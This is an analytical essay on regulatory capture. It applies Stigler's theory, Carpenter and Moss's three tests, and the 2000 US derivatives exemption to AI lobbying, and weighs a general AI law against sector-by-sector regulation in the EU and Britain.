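Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He was attacking the assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. An industry could ask the state for money, but it would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer, so it often does better if the state keeps newcomers out. When Stigler wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938.

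Industries also seek rules against substitutes. In the early 1930s, when lorries were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler thinks voters allow such rules because each voter loses too little to bother to learn about them, while the industry gains enough to pay for a campaign.

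He tested the theory on occupational licences, which make it a crime to do certain work without permission. Large occupations have more votes, and those concentrated in cities can organise more easily, so he expected both to win licences earlier. Data on 11 occupations, including lawyers and doctors, modestly supported the theory. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he admitted that the results weren't robust.

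A rule can also serve both the public and an industry's biggest firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a summary of a later Chicago economist's views, gives the example of American drug approval. Proving that a drug is safe and works is so expensive that large companies can afford it much more easily than small ones, but few patients would want to abolish the requirement. The AI Act's paperwork is probably also a heavier burden for a start-up than for Siemens.

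In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the American economist Bruce Yandle explained how such alliances work. While reviewing draft federal rules in the 1970s, he had been surprised to find that some companies feared losing costly regulations. His title refers to laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they get the Sunday customers.

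The campaign to keep medical devices fully under the AI Act had a similar mix of supporters. Consumer and doctors' federations worried about patients, while the testing companies also stood to earn fees. But we can't judge from those fees whether the Act's duties protect patients.

### Industries that want less of it

Stigler worried about industries that use regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add the opposite case, corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. They judge that industry pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it.

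Device makers seeking special treatment in AI law want fewer duties for themselves, so any capture there would be corrosive, meaning that it would weaken regulation. Therapists and lawyers who want limits on chatbots fit Stigler's theory better, because those limits could protect them from competition.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the industry has made a rule worse, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if lawmakers abolished or replaced the rule. The difference matters because people who detect capture often demand deregulation. If a lobby won one bad exemption from the AI Act, it would usually make more sense to remove the exemption than to repeal the Act.

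Industries can influence officials without bribes or job offers. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how officials can come to see the world as an industry does. They tend to trust people they regard as members of their own group, people of high status, and people they meet often. Kwak, a law professor, writes that in 2010, staff setting up the new federal consumer finance bureau visited a large financial company. When a company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," although they worked for the company's regulator.

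Kwak expects this influence to matter most when an issue is complicated and the agency has few people to study it. Much AI policy fits that description, because officials often depend on developers to explain what their systems do. But cultural capture is hard to prove, as Kwak (2016) fully concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. An official who agrees with an industry may have absorbed its outlook through social contact, or may have found its arguments convincing.

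### Three requirements

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too easily. A son who quarrelled bitterly with his father days before the father's murder is a reasonable suspect, they point out, but nobody should convict him on the quarrel alone. They ask anyone who claims capture to show three things:

- **A model of the public interest.** The critic must state what the rule ought to achieve, precisely enough for someone else to show that the statement is mistaken.
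- **A shift.** Policy must have moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- **Action and intent.** The industry must have pushed for the shift knowingly, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An industry's gain from a rule doesn't prove capture, because almost every rule leaves somebody better off. Stigler believed that one could work out a law's true purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that anyone who looks for winners this way is virtually certain to find some. The winners may have been lucky, or they may have gained from a rule that serves everyone, as seat belt makers did from laws requiring seat belts.

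Lobbying isn't enough to prove capture either. It shows that an industry tried to influence the law, but lobbyists may be telling lawmakers something true, and lawmakers may have intended to do the same thing anyway. Device makers lobbied hard against duplicate duties under the AI Act, and they appear to have been right about roughly half of those duties.

Even a revealing document may be weaker evidence of capture than it seems. In 1892 a railway lawyer, Richard Olney, advised the president of a railway company not to seek repeal of the law that created a federal railway commission. The commission would be useful, he wrote, because it would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it only records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

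Their standard is deliberately strict, and they admit it will miss some real cases. Companies rarely write down that they want a rule to protect people less. A lobbyist may also sincerely believe that what suits her industry suits the country, which makes the requirement of intent hard to meet however bad the result.

The public interest is the hardest of the three to pin down. Carpenter has suggested on the website ProMarket that one could derive it from the statutes Congress passed, so capture would mean policy that serves an industry instead of the statute's purpose. This works well for agencies, since one could compare, for example, the FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support software with the 2016 statute it interprets. But it works badly when lawmakers write the exemption into the statute, as they did in the AI Act, because the exemption then becomes part of the standard. A critic needs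 another standard, such as the purpose lawmakers gave for the general rule.

Carpenter and Moss also think that deregulation by an elected legislature is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters have had a say. That reasoning is fair for a law that voters argued about, but less persuasive for a definition in an annex that hardly any voter has heard of, as Stigler would expect.

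### The derivatives exemption of 2000

The United States has seen in finance what can follow when a claim to special treatment succeeds. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. Traders buy and sell some derivatives on exchanges and arrange others privately, or "over the counter". In a credit default swap, for example, one side pays regular premiums and the other promises to pay if a borrower defaults.

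Until the early 1990s, American law required most derivatives to trade on exchanges, under the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 1993 the CFTC exempted many private contracts between large institutions, businesses and very rich individuals. In May 1998, under a new chair, Brooksley Born, the CFTC asked for comments on whether these contracts needed more regulation.

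Other regulators objected at once. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, testified that regulating private deals between professionals was unnecessary, and the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator asked Congress to stop the CFTC from making new rules. In September 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had less than $5 billion in capital, came close to defaulting on derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion. The New York Federal Reserve thought the fund's failure would endanger the financial system and arranged a rescue by 14 of the fund's trading partners. Congress still passed the freeze a few weeks later.

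The regulators then wrote a joint report, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). It recommended taking most private financial derivatives out of the CFTC's law, and gave these reasons:

- "Sophisticated counterparties" didn't need the protection that ordinary investors need.
- Most dealers were already under direct or indirect federal oversight.
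- Traders could hardly manipulate something as large as the market for interest rates. (The regulators refused to extend the exemption to goods in finite supply, such as crops and metals, because they thought those markets easier to manipulate.)
- Doubts about whether the contracts were legal could drive the business abroad.

Born had left the CFTC by then, and her successor signed the report. Congress broadly followed the report's recommendations in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*.

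Two of these reasons closely resemble ones that industries now give about AI: that they are already regulated and that their risks are different. The argument about manipulation was good, and the regulators drew the exemption to fit it. The argument about sophisticated parties was much weaker. Orange County in California lost $1.5 billion on derivatives in 1994 and went bankrupt. The bank Merrill Lynch later paid $400 million to settle claims that it had misled the county, according to *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* by Public Citizen, a consumer group that criticised the exemption.

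The argument had a bigger flaw, which is that expertise protects only the parties to a contract, however well they understand it. Long-Term Capital Management's trading partners were some of the most sophisticated firms in the world, and the authorities still feared that its failure would harm everyone else. The regulators saw some of this danger and wanted oversight of the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. They also wanted closer checks on dealers' unregulated affiliates, which Greenspan declined to endorse. Sophistication was therefore a reason to drop duties that protect customers, but not duties that protect the financial system, such as setting aside money for losses.

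### Was it capture?

After the Act, the market grew more than sevenfold, to a face value of $672.6 trillion in June 2008. The insurer AIG had sold $79 billion of credit default swaps on risky mortgage securities without setting aside money to pay out on them. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescue AIG.

In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, called the exemption "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Born (2011) summarises the findings in *Deregulation*. She served on the commission and had lost the argument in 1998, so she had a personal reason to welcome its conclusion, but she supports her account with the commission's documents.

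Four of the ten commissioners dissented. Three of them thought the majority blamed American deregulation too much, because credit bubbles also grew and banks also failed in European countries with different rules. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy for the flood of bad mortgages and considered AIG an exception. Critics can also say that the Act changed less than it appears to, because the 1993 exemption already covered many of these contracts. Nobody can know whether the CFTC would have made AIG set money aside if Congress had left it free to do so.

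The first of Carpenter and Moss's requirements is fairly easy to meet. They ask for a model of the public interest that anyone can dispute, and a reasonable one is that private contracts shouldn't be able to impose huge losses on people who never signed them. It is harder to say whether people could have known in 2000 that the exemption went against this principle. Congress's own investigators had warned about the risks in 1994, and the near-default of 1998 was hard to miss. Kwak is more cautious about financial deregulation in general. He thinks much of it was open to plausible disagreement when officials adopted it, even though it looks terrible in hindsight.

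The Act did move policy towards what the industry wanted, because it removed the contracts from CFTC oversight and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. This requirement is largely met, although the contracts had been lightly regulated since 1993.

The industry also clearly took action. American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone* reported at the time that finance industry officials had opposed Born's proposal. The financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis, and people and committees connected with it gave more than $1 billion to federal election campaigns. But these totals cover every issue the sector cared about, so they don't show what it spent on derivatives.

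It is much less certain that the lobbying caused the exemption. Greenspan believed in free markets and would probably have recommended the same thing without any lobbying from banks. According to an internal White House memo, Williams (1999), in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, nearly all the differences between the agencies had been "resolved or smoothed over", so the regulators' unanimity hid some disagreement. It would be useful to know who had disagreed, what they gave up and whether the industry had anything to do with it.

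Capture is therefore plausible here but not proven. The lack of proof matters less than it might seem, because the main reason for the exemption was bad whoever supplied it, as anyone could have seen in 1999 by asking whom each duty was meant to protect. Congress came closer to answering that question in 2010, when it required dealers to put many derivatives through clearing houses. It made an exception for companies that use derivatives to limit the risks of an ordinary business, such as an airline fixing the price of its fuel, but even exempt trades must be reported, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2012).

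### What is known about AI lobbying

In an early study of capture in AI policy, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts, mostly about policy on general-purpose AI in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned ordinary advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mainly feared corrosive capture, which leads to weak rules or none. The study helps identify where to look for capture, but it records what experts suspect and can't show that capture changed any particular rule.

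In Europe, most of the lobbying numbers come from campaign groups that want to limit corporate lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI with senior Commission officials in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In October 2025 the same group and the German organisation LobbyControl estimated that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023. In the first half of 2025, shortly before the Commission proposed to amend the Act, large technology companies and their associations had 146 meetings with senior Commission staff. AI was the most common subject.

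These figures mostly come from the lobbyists' and officials' own public declarations, so they are fairly reliable about who met whom. They are little help in judging machine builders or device makers, because the spending figure covers only the digital industry, and it includes lobbying on every subject from advertising to copyright. A lopsided meeting count doesn't determine the result. Kwak reports that when the CFTC was writing the new derivatives rules in early 2011, its chairman estimated that more than 90% of its 475 recent meetings were with large institutions and companies. The rules that followed were still far stricter than what they replaced, though they might have been stricter again if most of the meetings had been with consumer groups.

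Comparing texts can be more informative than counting meetings. In a 2022 paper to EU officials, which *Time* published in 2023, OpenAI argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves, and the final AI Act doesn't automatically treat them as high-risk. In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposed changes to EU digital law, article by article, with the requests of large technology companies.

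Such comparisons identify both a request and a result, but a list of successes makes any lobby look powerful. A fair count would include the failures, and there were several in the 2026 amendment of the AI Act. The device makers didn't get their move to Section B, BVMed got half the delay it wanted, and lawmakers rewrote VDMA's clause on sector law to require equal protection. Researchers could record every request in the industry's position papers, count how many of them lawmakers adopted, and compare that rate with the rate for trade unions and consumer groups.

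American lobbying on AI has grown quickly too. According to the research group OpenSecrets, 648 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 a year earlier. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million. The sums raised for political campaigning are now much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to oppose what it regards as excessive state regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

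The split between the AI companies makes it harder to say what "the industry" wants. A critic following Stigler might suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford, while one following Carpenter and Moss might suspect Leading the Future of corrosive capture. Both suspicions are about motive, so the effects of the rules each group of donors wants deserve equal scrutiny.

### The machinery exemption and legal chatbots

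Two recent cases fit the two kinds of capture. Moving machinery law to Section B of the AI Act reduced an industry's direct duties, while New York's pending bill on chatbots that give legal and other professional advice would restrict a competitor to those professions.

| | Machinery | New York's chatbot bill |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the public interest | People near machines are protected at least as well as under the AI Act | People can get legal help that is accurate and affordable |
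| Shift away from it | Not yet known for safety; yes for workers' right to be told about AI | None so far, because the bill hasn't passed |
| Action by the industry | Yes, in public | Not established |
| Intent to reduce protection | Some evidence | Not established |
| Evidence still missing | The Commission's new machinery rules, and records of why governments chose machinery | Who asked for the bill, and how chatbot advice compares with having no lawyer |

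The strongest evidence against the machine builders is VDMA's draft clause, which would have set aside the AI Act even where a product law covered the same risks badly. An association that only wanted to avoid duplication could have asked for the equivalence test instead. But trade associations often ask at first for more than they expect to get, and VDMA may have believed that machinery law was good enough.

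Whether workers end up less safe depends on machinery rules that the Commission has yet to write. If those rules are late or weak, the argument that the exemption resulted from capture will be much stronger. The German government is known to have pushed for the exemption, but less is known about why. Notes from the Council's working groups would show whether other governments accepted the machine builders' argument about overlap or agreed to the exemption in return for something else. Journalists and researchers can request these documents, although governments often withhold parts of them.

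Stigler's theory gives good grounds for suspicion about restrictions on legal chatbots, since lawyers earn money from work that chatbots might do. But a motive doesn't show that lawyers influenced the rules. The New York bill also covers medicine and other professions, and people misled by a chatbot have their own reasons to support it. Lobbying records and correspondence with the bill's sponsors could show whether bar associations shaped the bill or only welcomed it.

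Lawmakers could also test the legal profession's motives, as they could with Illinois's therapists, by offering to exempt software that has proved its quality. If bar associations rejected the exemption no matter how strict the required proof, that would be better evidence of their motives than lawyers' incomes are.

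## Is one general law with exceptions better than separate laws for each sector?

An industry can weaken a general law by winning exemptions, and it can also weaken its own sector's law, so the risk of capture doesn't show which kind of law is better. The EU passed a general law on AI and then made exceptions to it, while Britain has left AI mostly to each sector's existing regulators. The 2026 amendment of the AI Act didn't settle the argument, and people on both sides criticised it.

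### The case for sector laws

In November 2025, *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) made a detailed proposal for a sector-led AI Act. It would move all the product laws in Section A to Section B, so that medical device law, toy law and the others would each contain their own AI rules. The European Parliament voted for much the same thing four months later. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks.

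The researchers interviewed companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025. They held 15 interviews, mostly video calls of 38 to 55 minutes, and then a workshop with 15 participants. They chose people to get a range of views, from small start-ups to BMW and the software company SAP. This method is good for finding out what bothers companies, but it can't show how common each complaint is, and the results are the companies' own descriptions of their work.

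Most companies supported the Act's aims but objected to doing the same work twice. N26, a German online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with the German rules on how banks manage risk. Tiplu, which makes software for hospitals, said that the only "really new" requirement was human oversight. BMW asked whether a brake assistant would become any safer if the AI Act regulated it on top of vehicle law. SAP said it would rather comply with one European law than 27 national ones, but that argument has little to do with sector laws.

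N26's figure compares what two sets of rules require, and the remaining tenth could include the duty that matters most to loan applicants. Tiplu's head of compliance also said that device law "implicitly" requires much of what the AI Act makes explicit, such as data quality. An explicit duty would be much easier for an inspector to enforce against a careless company, though a careful company may notice little difference.

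A better argument for sector laws is that one wording can't suit every use of AI. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and accuracy usually means the share of answers that are correct. Hacker and colleagues point out that this measure can be dangerously misleading in medicine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A program that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate and misses all 10. A program that finds nine of them and raises 50 false alarms is only 94.9% accurate, but doctors would much prefer it. Medical device law instead requires a clinical evaluation and a weighing of benefits against risks. In lending, overall accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model treats women worse than men, so lenders need another measure.

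However, the study's own remedy is to replace the term "accuracy" in the AI Act with "performance", measured in a way that suits the context. Lawmakers could do that without removing any sector from the general law.

The study's main proposal would require each sector to update its law by a fixed date, such as 2 August 2028. A sector that missed the date would automatically return to Section A. The study also proposes removing credit scoring and insurance from Annex III, leaving them to financial law, and writing a separate directive on AI at work.

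Some reasons for a separate directive are legal. The EU passed most of the AI Act under its power to regulate the internal market, which under the Treaty doesn't cover the rights and interests of employees. A court might therefore strike down the Act's provisions for workers. A directive based on the EU's social policy powers would avoid this problem and require the Commission to consult unions and employers first. The AI Act also allows emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons, while the EU's directive on platform workers, such as delivery riders, has no such exception. A separate directive could remove this inconsistency.

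The proposal's main weakness is that Hacker and colleagues expect the updates to deal mostly with human oversight. Participants in the interviews and workshop named that duty, but medical device law also seems to lack rules on training data and automatic logs. A sector could meet the deadline by adding a weak paragraph on human oversight, and the proposal has no rule that would return it to Section A. Applying the equivalence test to each update would fix this, but someone would have to make the comparison for every duty in every sector.

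Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the amended Act for a different reason. She thinks the EU overregulates AI and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she called the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. She is right about most companies. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications has largely the same duties as before and 16 more months to prepare. Her criticism fits machine builders less well, and device makers may yet escape some duties through the equivalence test. But if the duties are too heavy, moving them into sector laws won't help much, because Section B laws are supposed to include the same requirements, so lawmakers would have to make the duties lighter.

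### The case for a general law

On 5 May 2026, a day before the final trilogue, consumer, digital rights and children's rights groups asked lawmakers not to change the AI Act's scope. BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argues that the sector laws offer no protection equivalent to the Act's, so there is no duplication to remove. This is too strong, because the Machinery Regulation has rules on machine learning and medical device law probably matches about half of the Act's main duties.

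The letter is more convincing about the work involved. Lawmakers would have to write AI requirements into about twelve laws, each with its own definitions and enforcement authorities, and the resulting rules might have no common minimum. The plan to update every sector by August 2028 depends on the Commission meeting that deadline, but it missed its deadline for a single set of guidelines on high-risk systems. The EU also wrote its new toy safety law assuming that the AI Act would deal with most AI risks in toys, so taking toys out of the Act would leave a gap in the toy law.

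Some uses of AI don't belong to any one sector. Employers in every industry rank job applicants, and neither the bank supervisor nor the aviation authority is responsible for hiring in general. Under a sector-led approach, lawmakers have to notice each such use and write a law for it. Hacker and colleagues propose a directive on AI at work that would apply to employers in every industry, so even their sector-led plan includes a general law for one use.

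Many companies also sell the same AI to several sectors. Suppose hospitals, banks and employers all use a program that summarises documents but sometimes leaves out an important condition. The health regulator might receive four complaints, the bank supervisor three and the labour inspectorate two, and each might blame careless users. An authority that saw all nine would be more likely to suspect the program. A general law also helps the seller, which can prepare one set of documents instead of one for each sector.

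A general law can give people the same rights whoever makes the decision. Under the AI Act, someone rejected for a job, a loan and a university place with the help of AI can ask for an explanation of each decision. In the United States, the lender must give reasons, but the employer usually doesn't have to. The German consumer federation vzbv (2025) warned that a narrower AI Act would stop consumers from exercising their rights. But a general law can still leave gaps if it depends on a list of uses, and the AI Act's list leaves out software that prices car insurance or checks health insurance claims.

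Finally, few authorities employ people who can examine a machine learning system, so it makes sense to share them. The data protection authorities of the EU countries work together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In January 2026, before the Parliament voted to move the product laws, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gave a joint opinion on the Commission's proposed amendments. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported simplification but said it must not weaken fundamental rights. They said it was essential for data protection authorities, the Commission's AI Office and the authorities that enforce the AI Act to cooperate. They also wanted a clear limit on the AI Office's new role in supervising systems built on general-purpose models, so that it wouldn't overlap with the EDPS's independent oversight of AI in EU institutions. A central team of experts therefore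 needs agreed boundaries as much as sector regulators do.

General laws can conflict with each other too. A company that wants to know whether its hiring software is biased against an ethnic minority may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called this a "compliance dilemma" in the Bertelsmann study. The Commission proposed allowing the use of such data to detect and correct bias in any AI system, with safeguards. The EDPB and EDPS wanted to limit this to cases where bias could do serious enough harm. With either version, lawmakers can settle the conflict once for every sector instead of repeating the fix in each sector's law.

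### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government decided not to propose a general AI law. It set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, and asked regulators to apply them under their existing powers. It also created a few "central functions" within government to support and coordinate the regulators. Britain's approach is sector-led only for AI itself, since its general laws on data protection and discrimination (the Equality Act 2010) still protect people in every sector.

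For *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, commissioned case studies of how well regulators had handled medicines, financial services and the cutting of carbon emissions. The studies drew on interviews, workshops and published research. These fields share some of AI's difficulties, such as a few powerful companies and systems that outsiders can't easily understand.

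The case studies suggest that sector regulators can work well if they are independent and have enough money and legal power. They work worse if the government gives them conflicting goals. Britain has told some regulators to promote growth and competitiveness as well as safety, and its financial regulators have had a secondary duty of this kind since 2023. Davies and Smakman found that such goals can undermine safety without much benefit to the public.

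Davies and Smakman also found that monitoring of products after sale had worked poorly in some sectors, though more money could improve it, and that successful regimes gave people somewhere to take a complaint, such as an ombudsman. They concluded that Britain lacked a coordinated approach to AI, and recommended keeping the existing bodies but giving them new powers and a basis in statute. These judgements come from three case studies, none of which measured how well a regulator had dealt with AI. But they weaken the idea that good regulators in some sectors make coordination unnecessary.

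Finance should be one of the easier tests for Britain, because its financial regulators are large and have strong powers. In February 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee began an inquiry into whether they were doing enough about AI. It received 84 written submissions, along with letters from six major AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

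The Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. It found that 75% of financial firms in Britain were using AI, and that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see approach", according to Sagar's *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks* (2026). The committee worried about decisions that customers can't understand, the exclusion of disadvantaged people, fraud, and unregulated financial advice from chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026).

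Most of its recommendations were for the existing regulators. It wanted the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI. It also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers should understand the systems they use, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*.

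The Bank rejected the criticism. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its deputy governor, Breeden (2026), wrote on 1 April that it was already acting rather than waiting to see. The committee published the replies from the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury on 16 April. The Treasury agreed that safe adoption of AI offers significant opportunities for consumers and the economy, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

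The committee judged what regulators had done and didn't measure how many customers AI had harmed, so its findings show a risk more than a failure. A general law like the EU's AI Act wouldn't remove all of that risk. The Act doesn't require stress tests of financial markets or treat a chatbot as high-risk merely because people ask it about pensions.

Two of the problems do come from dividing responsibility by sector. First, the FCA supervises financial firms, so a general chatbot that ends up giving financial advice may fall outside its control. Second, the Treasury can designate an outside company as critical to the financial system, which lets financial regulators oversee its services to banks. It had not designated any AI or cloud provider when the committee reported, and a designation would protect only finance, though hospitals and courts may rely on the same provider. These gaps are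 probably wider in hiring, which has no regulator of its own in Britain and is split between the equality and data protection authorities, each covering part of it.

### A general minimum with sector detail

Lawmakers can combine the two approaches, and most real regulatory systems already do. One design uses a general law to set minimum requirements for every sector and sector rules to add detail. For example, the general law could require every high-risk AI system to perform well enough for its purpose. Device rules would then limit how many tumours a program may miss, and lending rules would limit the difference in error rates between men and women. The 2026 machinery compromise follows this pattern because it requires the Commission to write AI requirements consistent with the Act into machinery law.

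This design protects people in sectors whose own law is weak, and it avoids the problem with words like "accuracy". It can also prevent duplication with little extra work. N26 wanted the German supervisor to add the missing requirements, such as human oversight, to the rules banks already follow, so its staff could work from one rulebook.

The main drawback is that the detail takes time and expertise to write. Until it exists, companies have only a vague minimum to follow. A small legal technology firm complained in the Bertelsmann study that the technical standards would probably arrive in August 2026, the month its duties were then due to start.

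Whoever writes the detailed rules can weaken the law's minimum requirements. BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* raised this concern about the Commission's new power to limit the Act's duties. Companies will influence the details because they have much of the necessary knowledge. Davies and Smakman recommend that regulators and independent bodies lead the development of tests, to avoid conflicts of interest. This is good advice, but the public bodies then have to pay for people who can do the work.

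### Sector regulators enforcing a common rule

Another design keeps one set of duties and lets each sector's regulator enforce them, as the AI Act does for banks. Inspectors then know the business, and companies deal with fewer authorities. The head of Zana Technologies, a health software company, feared that a notified body might finish checking a device under device law but have no time to check its AI until later. She wanted a single combined review, which would also spare overworked inspectors from examining the same device twice.

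The drawback is that different regulators may read the same duty differently. A bank supervisor might accept a yearly test for bias while a labour authority requires one every month, and a company answering to both would have to meet the stricter requirement or make two versions of its product. In the EU, interpretations can differ between the 27 member countries as well as between sectors. Empion, a German recruitment technology company, complained that many countries still had no supervisor for the AI Act and that some planned several separate offices. A central body can reduce the differences by publishing shared interpretations and lending out its experts, but it needs staff and some authority over the other regulators.

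Putting one regulator in charge can also weaken another. The Commission proposed that bodies protecting fundamental rights should send their requests to companies through the authorities that enforce the AI Act. The EDPB and EDPS supported a single point of contact because it would be more efficient, but they wanted the law to make clear that it only passes requests on, so that data protection authorities keep their independence and powers. Otherwise an authority friendly to an industry could slow down an investigation by a stricter one.

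### Exemptions that expire or require reports

Lawmakers can also give an exemption a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless they renew it. Without one, temporary or badly justified exemptions tend to last, because the industry has a strong reason to defend them and few other people notice them.

The Bertelsmann study proposes a conditional exception, under which machinery would automatically return to Section A, and so to the full AI Act, if its new rules came late. The main advantage is that this would shift the risk of delay from workers to the industry, which would then have a strong reason to help the Commission finish on time.

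The disadvantage is uncertainty. In the spring of 2028, a lift maker might not know whether the AI Act or an updated lift law would apply to it that August. It might have to prepare for both, and notified bodies might train staff for checks that never take place. Lawmakers may also give in and extend the exemption when the date comes. The 2026 law that postponed the AI Act's main high-risk duties took effect only six days before they were due to start. Renewal can become a formality if no one has collected evidence on how the exemption worked.

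Required reports can supply that evidence. Connecticut's attorney general published figures on complaints about exempt organisations before legislators narrowed the state's exemption for financial firms. The AI Act provides similar evidence by requiring providers to register systems they judge not to be high-risk, but the Commission proposed to drop this requirement. The EDPB and EDPS objected that companies would then have an incentive to "unduly claim exemptions" and avoid public scrutiny. Lawmakers kept the registration but reduced the information that companies must provide, according to *The AI Omnibus* by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. That makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company was right to claim an exemption.

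Reports take companies some time and are useful only if somebody reads them. But registration is much less of a burden than the full set of duties. A representative of the forklift maker Jungheinrich told the Bertelsmann researchers that he would rather register a system than write and update 20 or 50 documents about it.
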